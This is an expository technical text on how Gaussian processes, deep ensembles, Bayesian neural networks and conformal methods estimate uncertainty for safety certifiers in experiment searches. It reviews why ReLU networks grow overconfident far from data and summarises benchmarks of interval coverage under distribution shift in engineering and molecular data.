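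Large data sets are no longer a sufficient reason to replace a Gaussian process with a neural network. Approximations whose computation grows linearly with the number of readings can handle hundreds of thousands of them, and most safe searches produce a few hundred at most. Molecules and sequences aren't a sufficient reason either, since kernels for them exist and predict well. A grid over a high-dimensional space is too large to search, but that is a problem with the search procedure. A Gaussian process can score candidates from a generator one at a time, as a network would.

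High dimension is an obstacle for both Gaussian processes and neural networks. Any certifier that rejects experiments unlike those already tested will approve only a tiny part of a 36-dimensional space. To approve more from the same readings, a certifier must treat more experiments as similar, whether through an additive kernel, an embedding or a network's weights. The two kinds of model are also not sharply distinct, since certain networks become Gaussian processes as their width approaches infinity.

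The better argument for networks is that they can learn from data which inputs to treat as similar. A chemist can justify a length-scale for a feed rate, but nobody can specify in advance which changes to a peptide matter for toxicity. A network trained on large collections of related molecules may learn much of this. But the user loses the automatic rejection of experiments far from the data that a standard kernel provides.

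## Why do neural networks become confident far from their training data?

An ordinary neural network predicts an experiment's margin but doesn't compute a σ, let alone one that returns to a prior value far from the data. The user has to add a method for estimating how far off the prediction could be, and most of these methods can return a narrow interval for an experiment unlike any in the data.

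### From one network to an interval

The usual approach is to collect many networks that all fit the data and treat the spread of their predictions as uncertainty. A deep ensemble does this most directly. Following *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016), the user trains M copies of the same network from different random starting weights. Member m predicts a margin μₘ(x) and a noise variance σₘ²(x), and the ensemble's prediction μ(x) is the average of the M margins. Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026), in *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, split the variance into two parts:

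$$\sigma^2(x) = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sigma_m^2(x)}_{\text{noise}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\big(\mu_m(x)-\mu(x)\big)^2}_{\text{disagreement}}.$$

Suppose five ensemble members predict margins of 3.8, 3.9, 4.0, 4.1 and 4.2, and each estimates the noise variance at 0.01. The variance between their predictions is 0.02, so the total variance is 0.03. The variance between predictions, equivalent to a standard deviation of 0.14, is the epistemic part needed for certification.

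A Bayesian neural network starts from a prior distribution p(w) over the weights w, and Bayes' rule turns it into a posterior p(w | D) given the data D. The prediction averages over all possible weights:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\, p(w \mid D)\, dw.$$

Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a network of useful size, so BNNs differ mainly in how they approximate it. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) simulates a particle moving over the posterior and records its position at intervals. Each position is a set of weights, and in the long run more probable sets turn up more often. Researchers treat HMC as the reference method, but it takes a great deal of computation. *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues, 2025) cites the largest HMC experiment, in which some runs needed more than 60 million passes through a standard set of small images.

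Variational inference takes less computation. It searches a simple family of distributions for the one closest to the posterior. In the common mean-field version, every weight has its own independent Gaussian. Monte Carlo dropout repeats each prediction many times, switching off a random selection of units each time. A Laplace approximation places a Gaussian around the weights of a trained network. The Gaussian is narrow in directions where a small change in the weights would make the fit much worse, and wide where a change makes little difference. Many users apply the approximation only to the last layer.

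With any of these methods, the user can draw several sets of weights and use the formula above to compute their disagreement. Jordahn and colleagues point out that an ensemble is itself a rough approximation to the posterior. It gives equal probability to each trained network and none to any other set of weights.

### Straight lines beyond the data

Most networks consist of ReLU units, each of which outputs the sum of its weighted inputs, or zero if that sum is negative. Such a network divides the input space into a finite number of regions, and inside each region its output is a linear function plus a constant. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) prove that a ray from the origin in any direction eventually enters one region and never leaves it. From there on, the network's output changes at a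 constant rate along the ray. This result holds for any ReLU network, whether it predicts a margin or a class.

Members of an ensemble can therefore agree closely where none of them has seen data. Suppose five networks all predict a margin of 1 at the edge of the data, and beyond it their predictions rise with slopes of 0.28, 0.29, 0.30, 0.31 and 0.32. The last column of the table shows a Gaussian process with length-scale 1, a prior standard deviation of 1 and one noise-free reading of 1 at the edge. β is 2 for both the ensemble and the Gaussian process.

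| Distance beyond the data | Ensemble mean | Ensemble standard deviation | Ensemble lower bound | Gaussian process lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.3 | 0.01 | 1.27 | −0.98 |
| 3 | 1.9 | 0.04 | 1.82 | −1.99 |
| 10 | 4.0 | 0.14 | 3.72 | −2.00 |

In the reactor's units, the ensemble predicts that the run ten units beyond the data will peak forty degrees below the limit, give or take three, so it approves the run. The five networks would give the same prediction even if the coolant started to boil two units beyond the data. The Gaussian process does not approve the run, because its prediction has returned to the prior at that distance.

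The ensemble's disagreement grows with distance, but the predicted margin grows faster. With β = 2, the margin's lower bound rises by 0.30 − 2 × 0.014, or about 0.27, per unit. The user would have to set β above 28 to refuse the experiment at ten units. The slopes have a standard deviation of 0.014, which would have to exceed 0.15, half their average, for the lower bound to fall with distance at β = 2.

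If the margin had been shrinking at the edge of the data, the same five networks would have predicted a further decline, and the ensemble would have rejected the distant experiments. Far from the data, the ensemble mostly extends the last trend in its training data. False approvals are therefore most likely in directions where the margin was improving, and a chemist would want to explore those directions. Replacing ReLU with a unit that levels off, such as tanh, doesn't solve the problem, because networks that level off at similar values also agree.

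The ensemble in this example is already badly overconfident two or three length-scales from the training data, and ten units is only ten length-scales. Limits on real settings, such as a pump's maximum feed rate, mean that a network never has to make predictions at infinity, but they don't necessarily prevent overconfidence.

### How similar are the members?

The slopes above are invented. If independently trained networks usually had very different slopes, an ensemble would be a much better certifier. Vieira and colleagues trained ensembles of graph neural networks on eight data sets, two of them molecular, and measured how much the networks disagreed. A graph neural network represents a molecule as atoms joined by bonds and passes information along the bonds.

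The ensemble members barely disagreed on any of the eight. For regression, the disagreement term was well below the noise term, whereas earlier work on computer vision had found it about five times as large. On a small subset of QM9, a collection of molecules with computed properties, the ensemble's predictive score was nearly the same when Vieira and colleagues dropped the disagreement term. The ensemble predicted slightly better than a single network, but the gain came from averaging the predictions.

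It is acceptable for an ensemble's networks to disagree little near plentiful data, where there isn't much left to learn, but it is a problem where errors grow. In tests on shifted data from two non-molecular data sets, the ensemble's advantage over one network stayed just as small. On a road network with traffic sensors, the ensemble predicted speeds better than a constant guess did, but it was so overconfident that its probabilistic score was worse. A Gaussian process on the same roads was less certain farther from the sensors and scored best.

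When Vieira and colleagues averaged the members' weights into a single network, it generally performed worse than one member, which suggests that the members had found different weights for nearly the same function. They also prove a limit on how much the members can disagree at the nodes of a single graph, such as the road network. All members fit the same sensor readings, and passing messages makes predictions at neighbouring nodes similar, so disagreement is near zero at a sensor and can grow only gradually with distance from it. The proof doesn't cover predictions for whole molecules, because each molecule is a separate graph, so the evidence for them is only experimental. It also applies only to this type of network trained in the standard way, so a chemist using another type would have to measure the disagreement again.

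### When the network predicts a probability

Some certifiers predict the probability that an experiment is safe instead of a margin. This is classification, and most of the theory on overconfidence was developed for it. A classifier computes a score for each class and converts the scores into probabilities. With two classes, a single score f(x) is enough, and the probability of "safe" is 1/(1 + e^(−f(x))). Far from the data, f follows a straight line, so the probability approaches 0 or 1 unless the line is flat. If the average margin in the table were used as f, the predicted probability of safety would be 98.2 per cent at ten units, and at 100 units it would differ from 1 by less than one in a trillion.

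Hein and colleagues prove this for any number of classes and almost every direction, under a weak condition that rules out exact ties between classes. They note that the theorem doesn't apply directly to inputs with a limited range, such as pixel brightness. Dividing all the scores by a constant, a common way to correct overconfident classifiers, only makes the probability approach 1 more slowly.

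Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, show that a Gaussian distribution over the weights partly repairs this for two classes. In a standard approximation, it replaces the score by

$$z(x) = \frac{f(x)}{\sqrt{1+\pi v(x)/8}},$$

where v(x) is the variance of the score under the distribution. Far from the data, f grows in proportion to distance and v in proportion to its square. The numerator and the denominator then grow at the same rate, so z approaches a constant and the confidence stays below 1. This works even if only the last layer has a distribution over its weights. It also leaves the predicted class unchanged, so the user loses no accuracy.

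A confidence that stays below 1 can still be very high. If the score is three times its standard deviation in some direction, the confidence levels off at 99.2 per cent as experiments get further from the training data. The theorem is about classification, but the same growth rates would cause a similar problem in regression. If the predicted margin were always three standard deviations above zero, a certifier with β = 2 would approve every distant experiment in that direction.

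Raising the prior variance of the weights lowers the network's confidence far from the training data. Kristiadi and colleagues warn that it also lowers confidence near the data, where the network's predictions are good. A chemist who raised the variance enough to rule out the distant experiment might also have to reject experiments that the readings justify approving.

### Gaps inside the data

An experiment can also lie between two groups of past experiments, far from both. For example, the reactor runs safely at 5 and 9 ml/min, with noise-free readings of 2 at both settings, but overheats between 7 and 8. A Gaussian process with length-scale 1 gives a lower bound of −1.42 at 7 ml/min, so it does not certify that setting as safe.

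Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019), in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, prove limits on how uncertain some Bayesian neural networks can be between experiments. The theorems cover regression with one hidden layer of ReLU units. With Monte Carlo dropout that doesn't drop inputs, the variance at any point between two experiments is at most the larger of the variances at those two experiments. With a mean-field distribution, it is at most the sum of the two variances. This second bound holds along certain lines, including any line through the origin, for points nearer the origin than either end. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.1 at both 5 and 9 ml/min. At 7 ml/min, it can't exceed 0.1 with dropout, or 0.14 with a mean-field distribution on inputs centred at 7. If the network also predicts a safety margin of about 2 at 7 ml/min, a certifier that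 relies on it will approve the run.

The reason is visible in the formula for the variance. For fixed first-layer weights, it is

$$\mathrm{Var}[f(x)] = \sum_i \mathrm{Var}[w_i]\,\max(0, a_i(x))^2 + \mathrm{Var}[b],$$

where aᵢ(x) is the input to hidden unit i, wᵢ is the weight from that unit to the output, and b is a constant offset. Each term in the sum is either flat or curves upward, so the total can't bulge between two points where it is small. A bulge would need output weights that vary together, so that their effects cancel at the data and add up in the gap. Both methods rule this out by treating those weights as independent.

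With two hidden layers, the restriction disappears. Foong and colleagues prove that such networks can represent any continuous mean and variance if dropout isn't applied to the inputs. But training didn't find those solutions. In a gap between two clusters of data, variational inference and dropout often gave standard deviations a tenth of those from exact inference in an infinitely wide network, and adding layers didn't help. Even when the researchers started variational training with the right uncertainty in the gap, training removed it. HMC, which they ran for one and two hidden layers, agreed closely with the exact result. The overconfidence therefore came from the approximations, not the BNN itself.

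Gaps in the training data can matter even in high dimensions, where few experiments lie exactly between others. Foong and colleagues tested this with 14-dimensional data on ship engines. They started each model with five readings and added 50 more, always taking the point where the model's variance was highest, much as SafeOpt measures where its intervals are widest. The Gaussian process's final prediction error was 0.04, compared with 0.12 when points were picked at random. For one-layer variational inference, the error was 0.94 with points chosen by variance and 0.15 with random ones. Its variance was low near the centre, so many of the clusters there were never sampled.

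The Laplace approximation gives better uncertainty estimates if the user replaces the network with its linear approximation around the trained weights. *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) finds that this decades-old method represents uncertainty in gaps between training data far better than mean-field variational inference, though it is harder to scale to large networks.

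### A setting that never varied

HMC looks like the best of these methods so far, but it did badly in a test on image classification. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) describes a BNN using HMC that was over 5 per cent more accurate than an ordinary network on normal images. When the images were heavily pixelated, the BNN was 44 per cent accurate and the ordinary network 69 per cent.

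"Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift" explains the drop in accuracy with pixels that are black in every training image. The weights attached to such a pixel are always multiplied by zero, so the data provide no information about them and their posterior is the same as their prior. If noise brightens the pixel in a new image, the Bayesian neural network (BNN) multiplies it by weights drawn from the prior, which makes the prediction worse. Ordinary training usually includes a penalty on large weights, which pushes the unused ones to zero, so the network ignores the pixel. The same thing happens with any linear combination of inputs that is constant in the training data. Ensembles of ordinarily trained networks are robust for the same reason.

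For a safety certifier, the comparison could instead favor the BNN. Suppose the inputs to a reactor model include the share of a second solvent, which was zero in every past run. The model multiplies this share by a weight with a prior standard deviation of 1 and adds the result to its prediction. In a run with a share of 1, this term contributes a standard deviation of 1, or ten degrees, to the BNN's prediction. At β = 2, this lowers the bound by 2 if the other uncertainty is negligible. In an ensemble trained with the penalty, the weight is zero in every member. The predictions therefore don't depend on the second solvent, as with feature collapse, and the certifier approves the run.

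This argument is based on the mechanism. Izmailov and colleagues compared accuracy, which doesn't show whether the BNN's intervals were wide enough. Still, the argument suggests caution about their remedy, a prior that gives weights little variance in directions where the training data don't vary. The remedy made BNNs about as accurate as ensembles in several tests, but in the solvent example it would also remove most of the added uncertainty. They also mention that without the penalty, unused weights stay at their random starting values, so an ensemble trained that way would disagree about the second solvent.

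The prior matters as much to a BNN as the length-scale does to a Gaussian process, and it is harder to interpret. In *A Study of Bayesian Neural Network Surrogates for Bayesian Optimization*, Li, Rudner and Wilson (2023) fitted four points with HMC and varied one design choice at a time. A small prior variance made the uncertainty between the points collapse, while more or wider layers increased it. In a more extreme example from Foong and colleagues, a network with four hidden layers of 50 units and a standard normal prior on every weight has an output standard deviation of about 1,000 at the origin before it is fitted to any data.

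### Repairs

More exact inference helps in gaps between training data, but it doesn't fix the overconfidence that arises because a ReLU network's function becomes linear beyond the data. *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) traces this problem to the finite number of ReLU units. Each unit adds a bend to the function, and beyond the last bend the standard deviation can grow only in proportion to distance, as the mean does. Infinite width alone isn't enough, because a standard kernel for infinitely many ReLU units gives a standard deviation that grows at the same rate.

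Kristiadi and colleagues correct this overconfidence by adding a Gaussian process that corresponds to infinitely many ReLU units spread evenly out to infinity. With one input, its variance at distance r from the origin is τ²r³/3, where the user sets the scale τ². The mean prediction stays the same, but the standard deviation grows as r^1.5 and eventually exceeds the mean. The researchers prove that a classifier with C classes then approaches a probability of 1/C for each class far from the data. They can add the extra variance to an already trained network.

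The theorem is again about classification, but the extra variance can be added to the five-member regression example, with the origin at the edge of the data. With τ² = 0.03, the lower bound at ten units falls from 3.7 to −2.3, so the certifier refuses there, but it still approves everything up to about 5.7 units. With τ² = 0.003, it approves everything up to about 28 units. The theorem guarantees that the certifier will refuse at some distance, but the user's choice of τ² determines whether that distance is short enough to be useful.

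This added variance is tiny close to the data, so Kristiadi and colleagues also apply it to the network's hidden layers, where unfamiliar inputs may lie farther from familiar ones. They measured the share of unfamiliar images that pass a detector that accepts 95 per cent of familiar ones. The share fell from 24.8 to 3.6 per cent for a network trained on handwritten digits, but only from 69.5 to 63.0 per cent for one trained on photographs in 100 classes. For these results, they tuned τ² on artificial noise images. This tuning made the probabilities for familiar images slightly less accurate.

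Prior functions can make the predictions of ensemble members differ more. Each member becomes the sum of a trainable network and a random function that stays fixed during training. The trainable network has to cancel the random function at the data to fit the readings, but nothing forces it to do so elsewhere, so the members' predictions can move apart there. In the example, the random functions would need a standard deviation of about 2 at ten units to bring the lower bound down to zero. They also have to bend beyond the data, as the infinite set of ReLU units does. If a random function is a straight line from inside the data outwards, the trainable network can learn the opposite slope and continue it, so the two cancel everywhere.

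Distance-aware layers instead make the output depend on how far an input is from the training examples. Hein and colleagues prove that the simplest version becomes uncertain far from the training data. Its class scores are weighted sums of bumps exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²) centred on the training inputs xᵢ, so far from all of them every score approaches zero and the probabilities become nearly equal. For two classes with γ = ½ and a total weight difference of 10 between the classes, their bound puts both probabilities between 45 and 55 per cent at any point more than 3.05 units from every training example, which is far below any sensible threshold for approval. The guarantee applies to distances between the inputs that the layer receives, so a layer on top of learned features is still vulnerable to feature collapse.

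A classifier can also have an extra class for inputs that belong to none of the known ones. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that a suitably designed extra class prevents arbitrarily high confidence, and that in ReLU networks this class dominates the original ones far from the data. A certifier that predicts "safe" or "unsafe" could refuse to certify inputs assigned to the extra class. A network that predicts a margin has no classes, so it would need a separate classifier to identify these inputs.

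Jordahn and colleagues built ensembles of up to 20 members, with a distribution around each member, for images, text and molecules. These performed slightly better than plain ensembles on data from a different source, but large plain ensembles were generally better on familiar data. A certifier could accept that loss if it only meant wider intervals near past experiments, which would make it reject some safe runs. But the main score, the average log probability of the true values, doesn't show whether intervals were too wide or too narrow.

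## How often do uncertainty intervals miss when the data shift?

A direct way to test an uncertainty estimate is to train a model on one part of a data set, compute intervals for a part that differs, and count how many true values fall outside them. Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026) did this for 12 methods on seven engineering data sets in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*. Each method produced 95 per cent intervals, which should miss about one true value in twenty.

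### From a random split to extrapolation

Lawal and colleagues compared three levels of shift between the training and test data. The mildest was a random split, where both come from the same range. For the soft shift, they drew the training data mostly from one end of the range of a physical variable, such as outdoor temperature. In most of the data sets, the chance that a row went into the training set was 18 per cent if it was one standard deviation above the variable's average and 82 per cent if it was one standard deviation below.

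In five data sets, the hard shift removed the overlap between training and test inputs. For example, a model of concrete strength trained on samples up to 28 days old had to predict the strength of older ones, and a model of power-plant output trained on the coolest three quarters of the hours on record had to predict output in the hottest quarter. In the other two data sets, the inputs mostly stayed within the training range, but their relation to the quantity being predicted changed. A model of jet-engine wear was tested on engines with a type of fault absent from its training engines, and a cheap air-quality sensor calibrated before December was used through the winter.

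All tuning used only training data, because an engineer would have no other data. The table gives average coverage for seven of the methods. Width is the average interval width divided by the full range of the predicted quantity. The conformal methods adjust a model's intervals using its errors on held-out data.

| Method | Coverage, random split | Coverage, soft shift | Coverage, hard shift | Width, hard shift |
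|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 93% | 87% | 70% | 0.56 |
| Conformal Gaussian process | 96% | 94% | 75% | 0.67 |
| Deep ensemble | 96% | 91% | 60% | 0.41 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 96% | 93% | 65% | 0.31 |
| Variational BNN | 96% | 90% | 54% | 0.29 |
| Split conformal on decision trees | 96% | 89% | 48% | 0.22 |
| NGBoost (trees that predict a mean and a variance) | 88% | 81% | 40% | 0.15 |

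The neural methods look ready for use on a random split, but under hard shift the deep ensemble's intervals miss 40 per cent of the true values instead of 5 per cent. The two Gaussian-process methods miss least often but have the widest intervals.

The soft shift seems mild on average, but coverage was lower in some subgroups. The deep ensemble's intervals covered 91 per cent of the test points overall but 81 per cent in its worst subgroup, and for most other methods this gap was 5 to 10 points. On three data sets the subgroups were bands of the shifted variable itself, so the worst one was the band farthest from the training data. A search that expands outwards from a seed set would run its experiments in that band.

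The averages under hard shift also combine very different results. On the five extrapolation data sets, the 11 methods that always gave an interval covered 46 per cent on average, with individual results ranging from 0 to 100. On the engines and the air sensor, they averaged 81 per cent. The more a method's point predictions deteriorated, the more coverage it tended to lose (rank correlation 0.74). On a data set of yacht hulls, where resistance climbs steeply with speed, the median method's error grew 70-fold. The conformal Gaussian process still covered 32 per cent there, while the tree-based methods all covered 0 per cent.

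### Is the Gaussian process better, or just wider?

Coverage alone rewards wide intervals, so Lawal and colleagues ranked the methods by the Winkler score, which adds a penalty for misses to the width. For a 95 per cent interval from l to u and a true value y, it is

$$(u-l) + 40 \times (\text{distance from } y \text{ to the interval}).$$

Under hard shift, the methods' ranks showed no consistent difference in a statistical test (p = 0.63), and no method had the best (lowest) score on more than two of the seven data sets. The test has little power with so few data sets, so the methods may still differ.

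A tie on this score is limited evidence that two methods are equally safe as certifiers, because the score penalizes wide intervals and misses at the upper end, neither of which can by itself get an unsafe experiment approved. A user who cares only about safety might prefer the Gaussian process for its higher coverage, even at equal scores. But that coverage isn't dependable, since the conformal version covered all the test points on concrete and only a third of them on yachts.

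Much of this variation comes from the kernel. On a data set about a ship's gas turbine, a Gaussian process with the squared-exponential kernel covered every test point, but its intervals were twice as wide as the full range of the quantity being predicted. Tuning on the training data selected a rougher kernel, and coverage fell to 80 per cent. For the conformal version, coverage fell from 100 to 54 per cent. On a data set about the heating needs of buildings, the same choice raised coverage from 8 to 48 per cent for the plain Gaussian process and from 25 to 72 per cent for the conformal version.

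The user could not have known from the training data which kernel to choose. Across all the tuned methods, improvement on held-out training data predicted improvement on the random split and under soft shift, but not under hard shift, where the rank correlation was 0.04.

The 8 per cent coverage also shows that a Gaussian process does not always become uncertain soon enough. In these tests each input had its own length-scale, fitted to the training data. If an input's fitted length-scale is long, a value well outside the tested range still counts as close to the data. This may have happened with the buildings, which differed from the training set only in having more glass.

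A Gaussian process that does return to its prior far from the data is only as cautious as that prior. Lawal and colleagues rescaled the training targets to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, a common practice that normally makes the average training value the prior mean. This could be dangerous in a certifier. Suppose a chemist's past runs peaked 30 degrees below the limit on average, with a standard deviation of 10 degrees. For any setting far from the data, the Gaussian process would then predict a margin of about 30 degrees, with a standard deviation of about 10. With β = 2, the lower bound there is about 10 degrees, so the certifier approves every distant experiment. The reactor example in the first section avoided this problem because its prior mean was 0, exactly at the limit.

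On the air-sensor data, the Gaussian-process methods had the lowest coverage, 71 to 72 per cent, while other methods reached up to 92. Gaussian-process intervals widen when inputs are unfamiliar, but the winter readings looked much like earlier ones. When Lawal and colleagues followed one run month by month, coverage was low from the first month of winter and stayed low, with no gradual decline that might have served as a warning.

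### Declining to answer

The twelfth method, weighted conformal prediction, gives more weight to held-out errors from inputs that resemble the new one. When too few held-out inputs resemble it, the method returns an infinite interval, which provides no useful bound. Under hard shift, it returned infinite intervals for 85 per cent of test points on average, and for 98 per cent across the five extrapolation data sets.

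When a certifier abstains, it refuses the experiment, which is the right response if the data provide no information about that experiment. The drawback is the same as with an overly high norm bound in SafeOpt, because the search cannot start if the certifier never approves an experiment.

The method's intervals contained the true value for 97 per cent of the engine predictions it answered and 95 per cent of the air-sensor ones, although its guarantee doesn't hold when the relation between the inputs and the true value changes. On concrete, it answered only about eight points per run, and its intervals contained the true value for 67 per cent of those.

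The method abstained because it had too little relevant held-out data. Even with equal weights, a finite 95 per cent interval needs at least 19 held-out errors, and uneven weights reduce the effective sample size. Poor estimates of which past inputs are similar were not the cause. Lawal and colleagues checked this under soft shift, where they knew the correct weights, and the method abstained on 28 per cent of points with those weights and 26 per cent with estimated ones.

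Conformal coverage can also fail without any shift if the held-out data are too similar to the training data. The engine data contain many readings per engine. When Lawal and colleagues held out random readings instead of whole engines, split conformal coverage on new engines fell from 96 to 90 per cent, and from 90 to 78 per cent in the worst band of remaining engine life. The training data included other readings from the same engines, so the model's held-out errors were too small. A laboratory that runs many assays on one batch of cells would have the same problem with the next batch.

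### Molecules with new scaffolds

None of these data sets has more than 15 inputs, and no model trained on more than 3,000 rows. Results for molecules, which have far more degrees of freedom, depend on how researchers separate training from test data. *A Systematic Survey and Benchmark of Deep Learning for Molecular Property Prediction* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual options. A random split often puts molecules very similar to a test molecule in the training set. A scaffold split groups molecules by their core, which consists of the rings and the links between them, and puts each group entirely in either the training set or the test set. Other splits separate clusters of similar molecules, or use older assays for training and newer ones for testing.

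In *Adapting Evidential Neural Networks to Test-Time Neighbor Fusion Improves Molecular Property Prediction*, Gruich, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained five-member ensembles on eight molecular data sets and checked the ensembles' 90 per cent intervals.

| Property | Split | Training molecules | Coverage of 90% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acidity (pKa) | random | 6,996 | 84% |
| Blocking of a heart ion channel (hERG) | random | 6,690 | 54% |
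| Inhibition of the enzyme CDK2 | random | 1,648 | 59% |
| Inhibition of the enzyme BACE1 | random | 1,210 | 48% |
| Solar-cell efficiency | random | 272 | 34% |
| Lipophilicity | scaffold | 3,360 | 66% |
| Solubility in water | scaffold | 902 | 36% |
| Hydration energy | scaffold | 513 | 66% |

Coverage averages about 56 per cent for both the random and the scaffold splits. The properties differ between the two groups, so this doesn't prove that new scaffolds are harmless, but the intervals were clearly far too narrow even without them. The one good result, for acidity, may be an accident, because the ensemble's error in one of the five runs was about twice as large as in the others, and Gruich and colleagues suspect that this run inflated the average width.

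The molecular ensembles did much worse on random splits than the engineering ensembles, probably because of how the researchers trained them. The engineering ensembles also predicted the noise in each reading, while the molecular ones learned only to minimise squared error, so their intervals appear to reflect only disagreement between members. Part of the shortfall is therefore measurement noise. A safety certifier needs to bound the true margin q, and an interval that misses a noisy reading may still contain q. The miss rate for q could be a good deal lower than the table suggests, but calculating it requires knowing how noisy each assay is.

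Comparing the same property under both splits better isolates the effect of new scaffolds. Gruich and colleagues did this with evidential networks, which are single networks trained to output their own uncertainty. For CDK2, the error grew by a third on new scaffolds, while coverage barely changed, from 53 to 51 per cent. For the heart ion channel, the error grew by a similar amount and coverage rose from 52 to 63 per cent. The intervals widened on unfamiliar molecules but were already too narrow on familiar ones.

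A plain Gaussian process with a kernel based on shared molecular fragments had far better coverage. On random splits, its coverage was 90 per cent for BACE1 and 89 per cent for CDK2, almost exactly as intended. Its prediction errors were 32 and 41 per cent larger than the ensembles', so it needed wider intervals to reach that coverage. A chemist using it as a certifier would have to reject some safe molecules that a more accurate model could approve. The ensembles would give the chemist better predictions, but the chemist could not trust their stated intervals.

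Vieira and colleagues, who found that members of graph-network ensembles barely disagree, also compared an ensemble with a single network. On their subset of the QM9 molecules, the ensemble raised the probability assigned to the true values by only about 3 per cent, whereas gains of around 20 per cent are typical in computer vision. Calibration error rose slightly, from 0.57 to 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1, though that score doesn't show whether the intervals were too wide or too narrow. They built no shifted tests for either of their molecular data sets, so these figures are weak evidence of how ensembles perform on unfamiliar chemistry.

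### Ranking errors and sizing them

An uncertainty estimate can be good at ranking predictions from most to least reliable, or at giving the size of their errors. Suppose a model's errors on three experiments are 1, 2 and 4 units, and its intervals reach 0.5, 1 and 2 units to either side of the prediction. The intervals rank the predictions correctly, but all three miss the true values and would have to be twice as wide to include them.

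In the engineering tests, the members of deep ensembles disagreed more where they were wrong, but too little to make the intervals wide enough. Under hard shift, the median rank correlation between an ensemble's interval width and its actual error was 0.65, yet coverage was only 60 per cent. Split conformal prediction on decision trees had the opposite defect because it gives every prediction an interval of the same width, so rescaling could not make the width informative.

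In a certifier, β rescales the intervals. If errors were Gaussian, centred on zero and underestimated by the same factor everywhere, coverage of 60 per cent would mean that the true errors were 2.3 times as large as the ensemble's σ implied. The user would have to raise β from 1.96 to about 4.6 to restore 95 per cent coverage. But estimating that factor requires readings from the new region, and a safe search can't collect those until it has approved experiments there. Lawal and colleagues did not test whether a factor estimated from the training region would carry over.

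In *Adaptive Individual Uncertainty under Out-Of-Distribution Shift with Expert-Routed Conformal Prediction*, Badkul and Xie (2025) predicted how strongly small molecules bind to proteins and tested 90 per cent intervals on molecules with new scaffolds. They also scored how well the uncertainty estimates ranked predictions by error, by discarding the most uncertain predictions first and measuring how quickly the error of the rest fell. A lower score means better ranking.

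| Method | Coverage | Average width | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 16% | 0.37 | 0.59 |
| Gaussian process fitted to a network's errors | 27% | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Split conformal prediction | 91% | 3.97 | 0.80 |

Monte Carlo dropout ranked the errors nearly as well as any method in the study, but its intervals missed the true value five times out of six. Split conformal prediction sized its intervals correctly but ranked the errors worst. TESSERA, the method Badkul and Xie propose, uses a network made up of several expert subnetworks and sets the final interval widths conformally. Both versions covered 91 per cent of the true values, with ranking scores of 0.58 and 0.64 and slightly wider intervals.

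The Gaussian process results in this table are a reason not to generalize from the good results for BACE1 and CDK2. The model was trained on about 210,000 readings. Badkul and Xie attribute its narrow intervals partly to its assumption that all readings are equally noisy, when some assays are much noisier than others.

The conformal methods succeeded here but failed in the engineering tests, possibly because a new scaffold is a milder change than a temperature or speed beyond the training range. A molecule with a new scaffold still consists of familiar atoms and groups. Conformal intervals also remain reliable if the held-out molecules are about as unfamiliar to the network as the test molecules. Badkul and Xie caution that the guarantee can weaken when the two sets differ, and they left tests on unseen proteins for later work.

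Uncertainty estimates that rank predictions well are useful even when their sizes are wrong. Teufel, Leinweber and Friederich (2025), in *Improving Counterfactual Truthfulness for Molecular Property Prediction through Uncertainty Quantification*, combined an ensemble's disagreement with predicted variances and discarded the molecules with the highest uncertainty. This substantially reduced the average and largest errors on molecules outside the training distribution. A laboratory could use such a filter to decide which molecules to test first, but not to determine how many of the remaining predictions are wrong by more than the safety margin, because that depends on the sizes of the uncertainty estimates.

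Uncertainty estimates also don't always rank unfamiliar molecules above familiar ones. Gruich and colleagues checked how often a molecule with a new scaffold received a higher uncertainty than a familiar one, where guessing would give 50 per cent. The evidential network scored 60 per cent for CDK2 and 45 per cent for BACE1, so on BACE1 it tended to assign lower uncertainty to the unfamiliar molecules. Monte Carlo dropout scored 55 per cent for CDK2 and 68 per cent for BACE1.

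### From coverage to false approvals

It is tempting to read the deep ensemble's 40 per cent of misses as 40 per cent of approvals being unsafe. The two numbers are only loosely related. Every false approval is a miss at the lower end of the interval. If a share m of all candidates has margins below their intervals, and the certifier approves a share a of all candidates, then

$$\text{unsafe share of approvals} \le \frac{m}{a}.$$

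With 95 per cent coverage and misses split evenly between the two ends, m is 2.5 per cent. If a certifier approves half of all candidates, at most 5 per cent of its approvals are then false, but if it approves only a twentieth, up to 50 per cent could be. At the deep ensemble's coverage, m would be 20 per cent, and for a certifier that approves fewer than a fifth of candidates, the upper limit exceeds 100 per cent and is therefore uninformative. The lower limit is always zero, because all the misses could belong to experiments that are safe anyway or that the certifier refuses.

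The size of the predicted margins matters as much as coverage. The next table gives the chance that an approved experiment is unsafe if its lower bound is exactly zero, and the chance if its predicted margin is twice what approval requires. It assumes Gaussian errors centred on zero, stated uncertainties that are too small by the same factor everywhere, and β = 1.96.

| Coverage of 95% intervals | Unsafe, just approved | Unsafe, twice the required margin |
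|---|---|---|
| 95% (as intended) | 2.5% | 0.004% |
| 70% (Gaussian process, hard shift) | 15% | 1.9% |
| 60% (deep ensemble, hard shift) | 20% | 4.6% |
| 54% (variational BNN, hard shift) | 23% | 7.0% |

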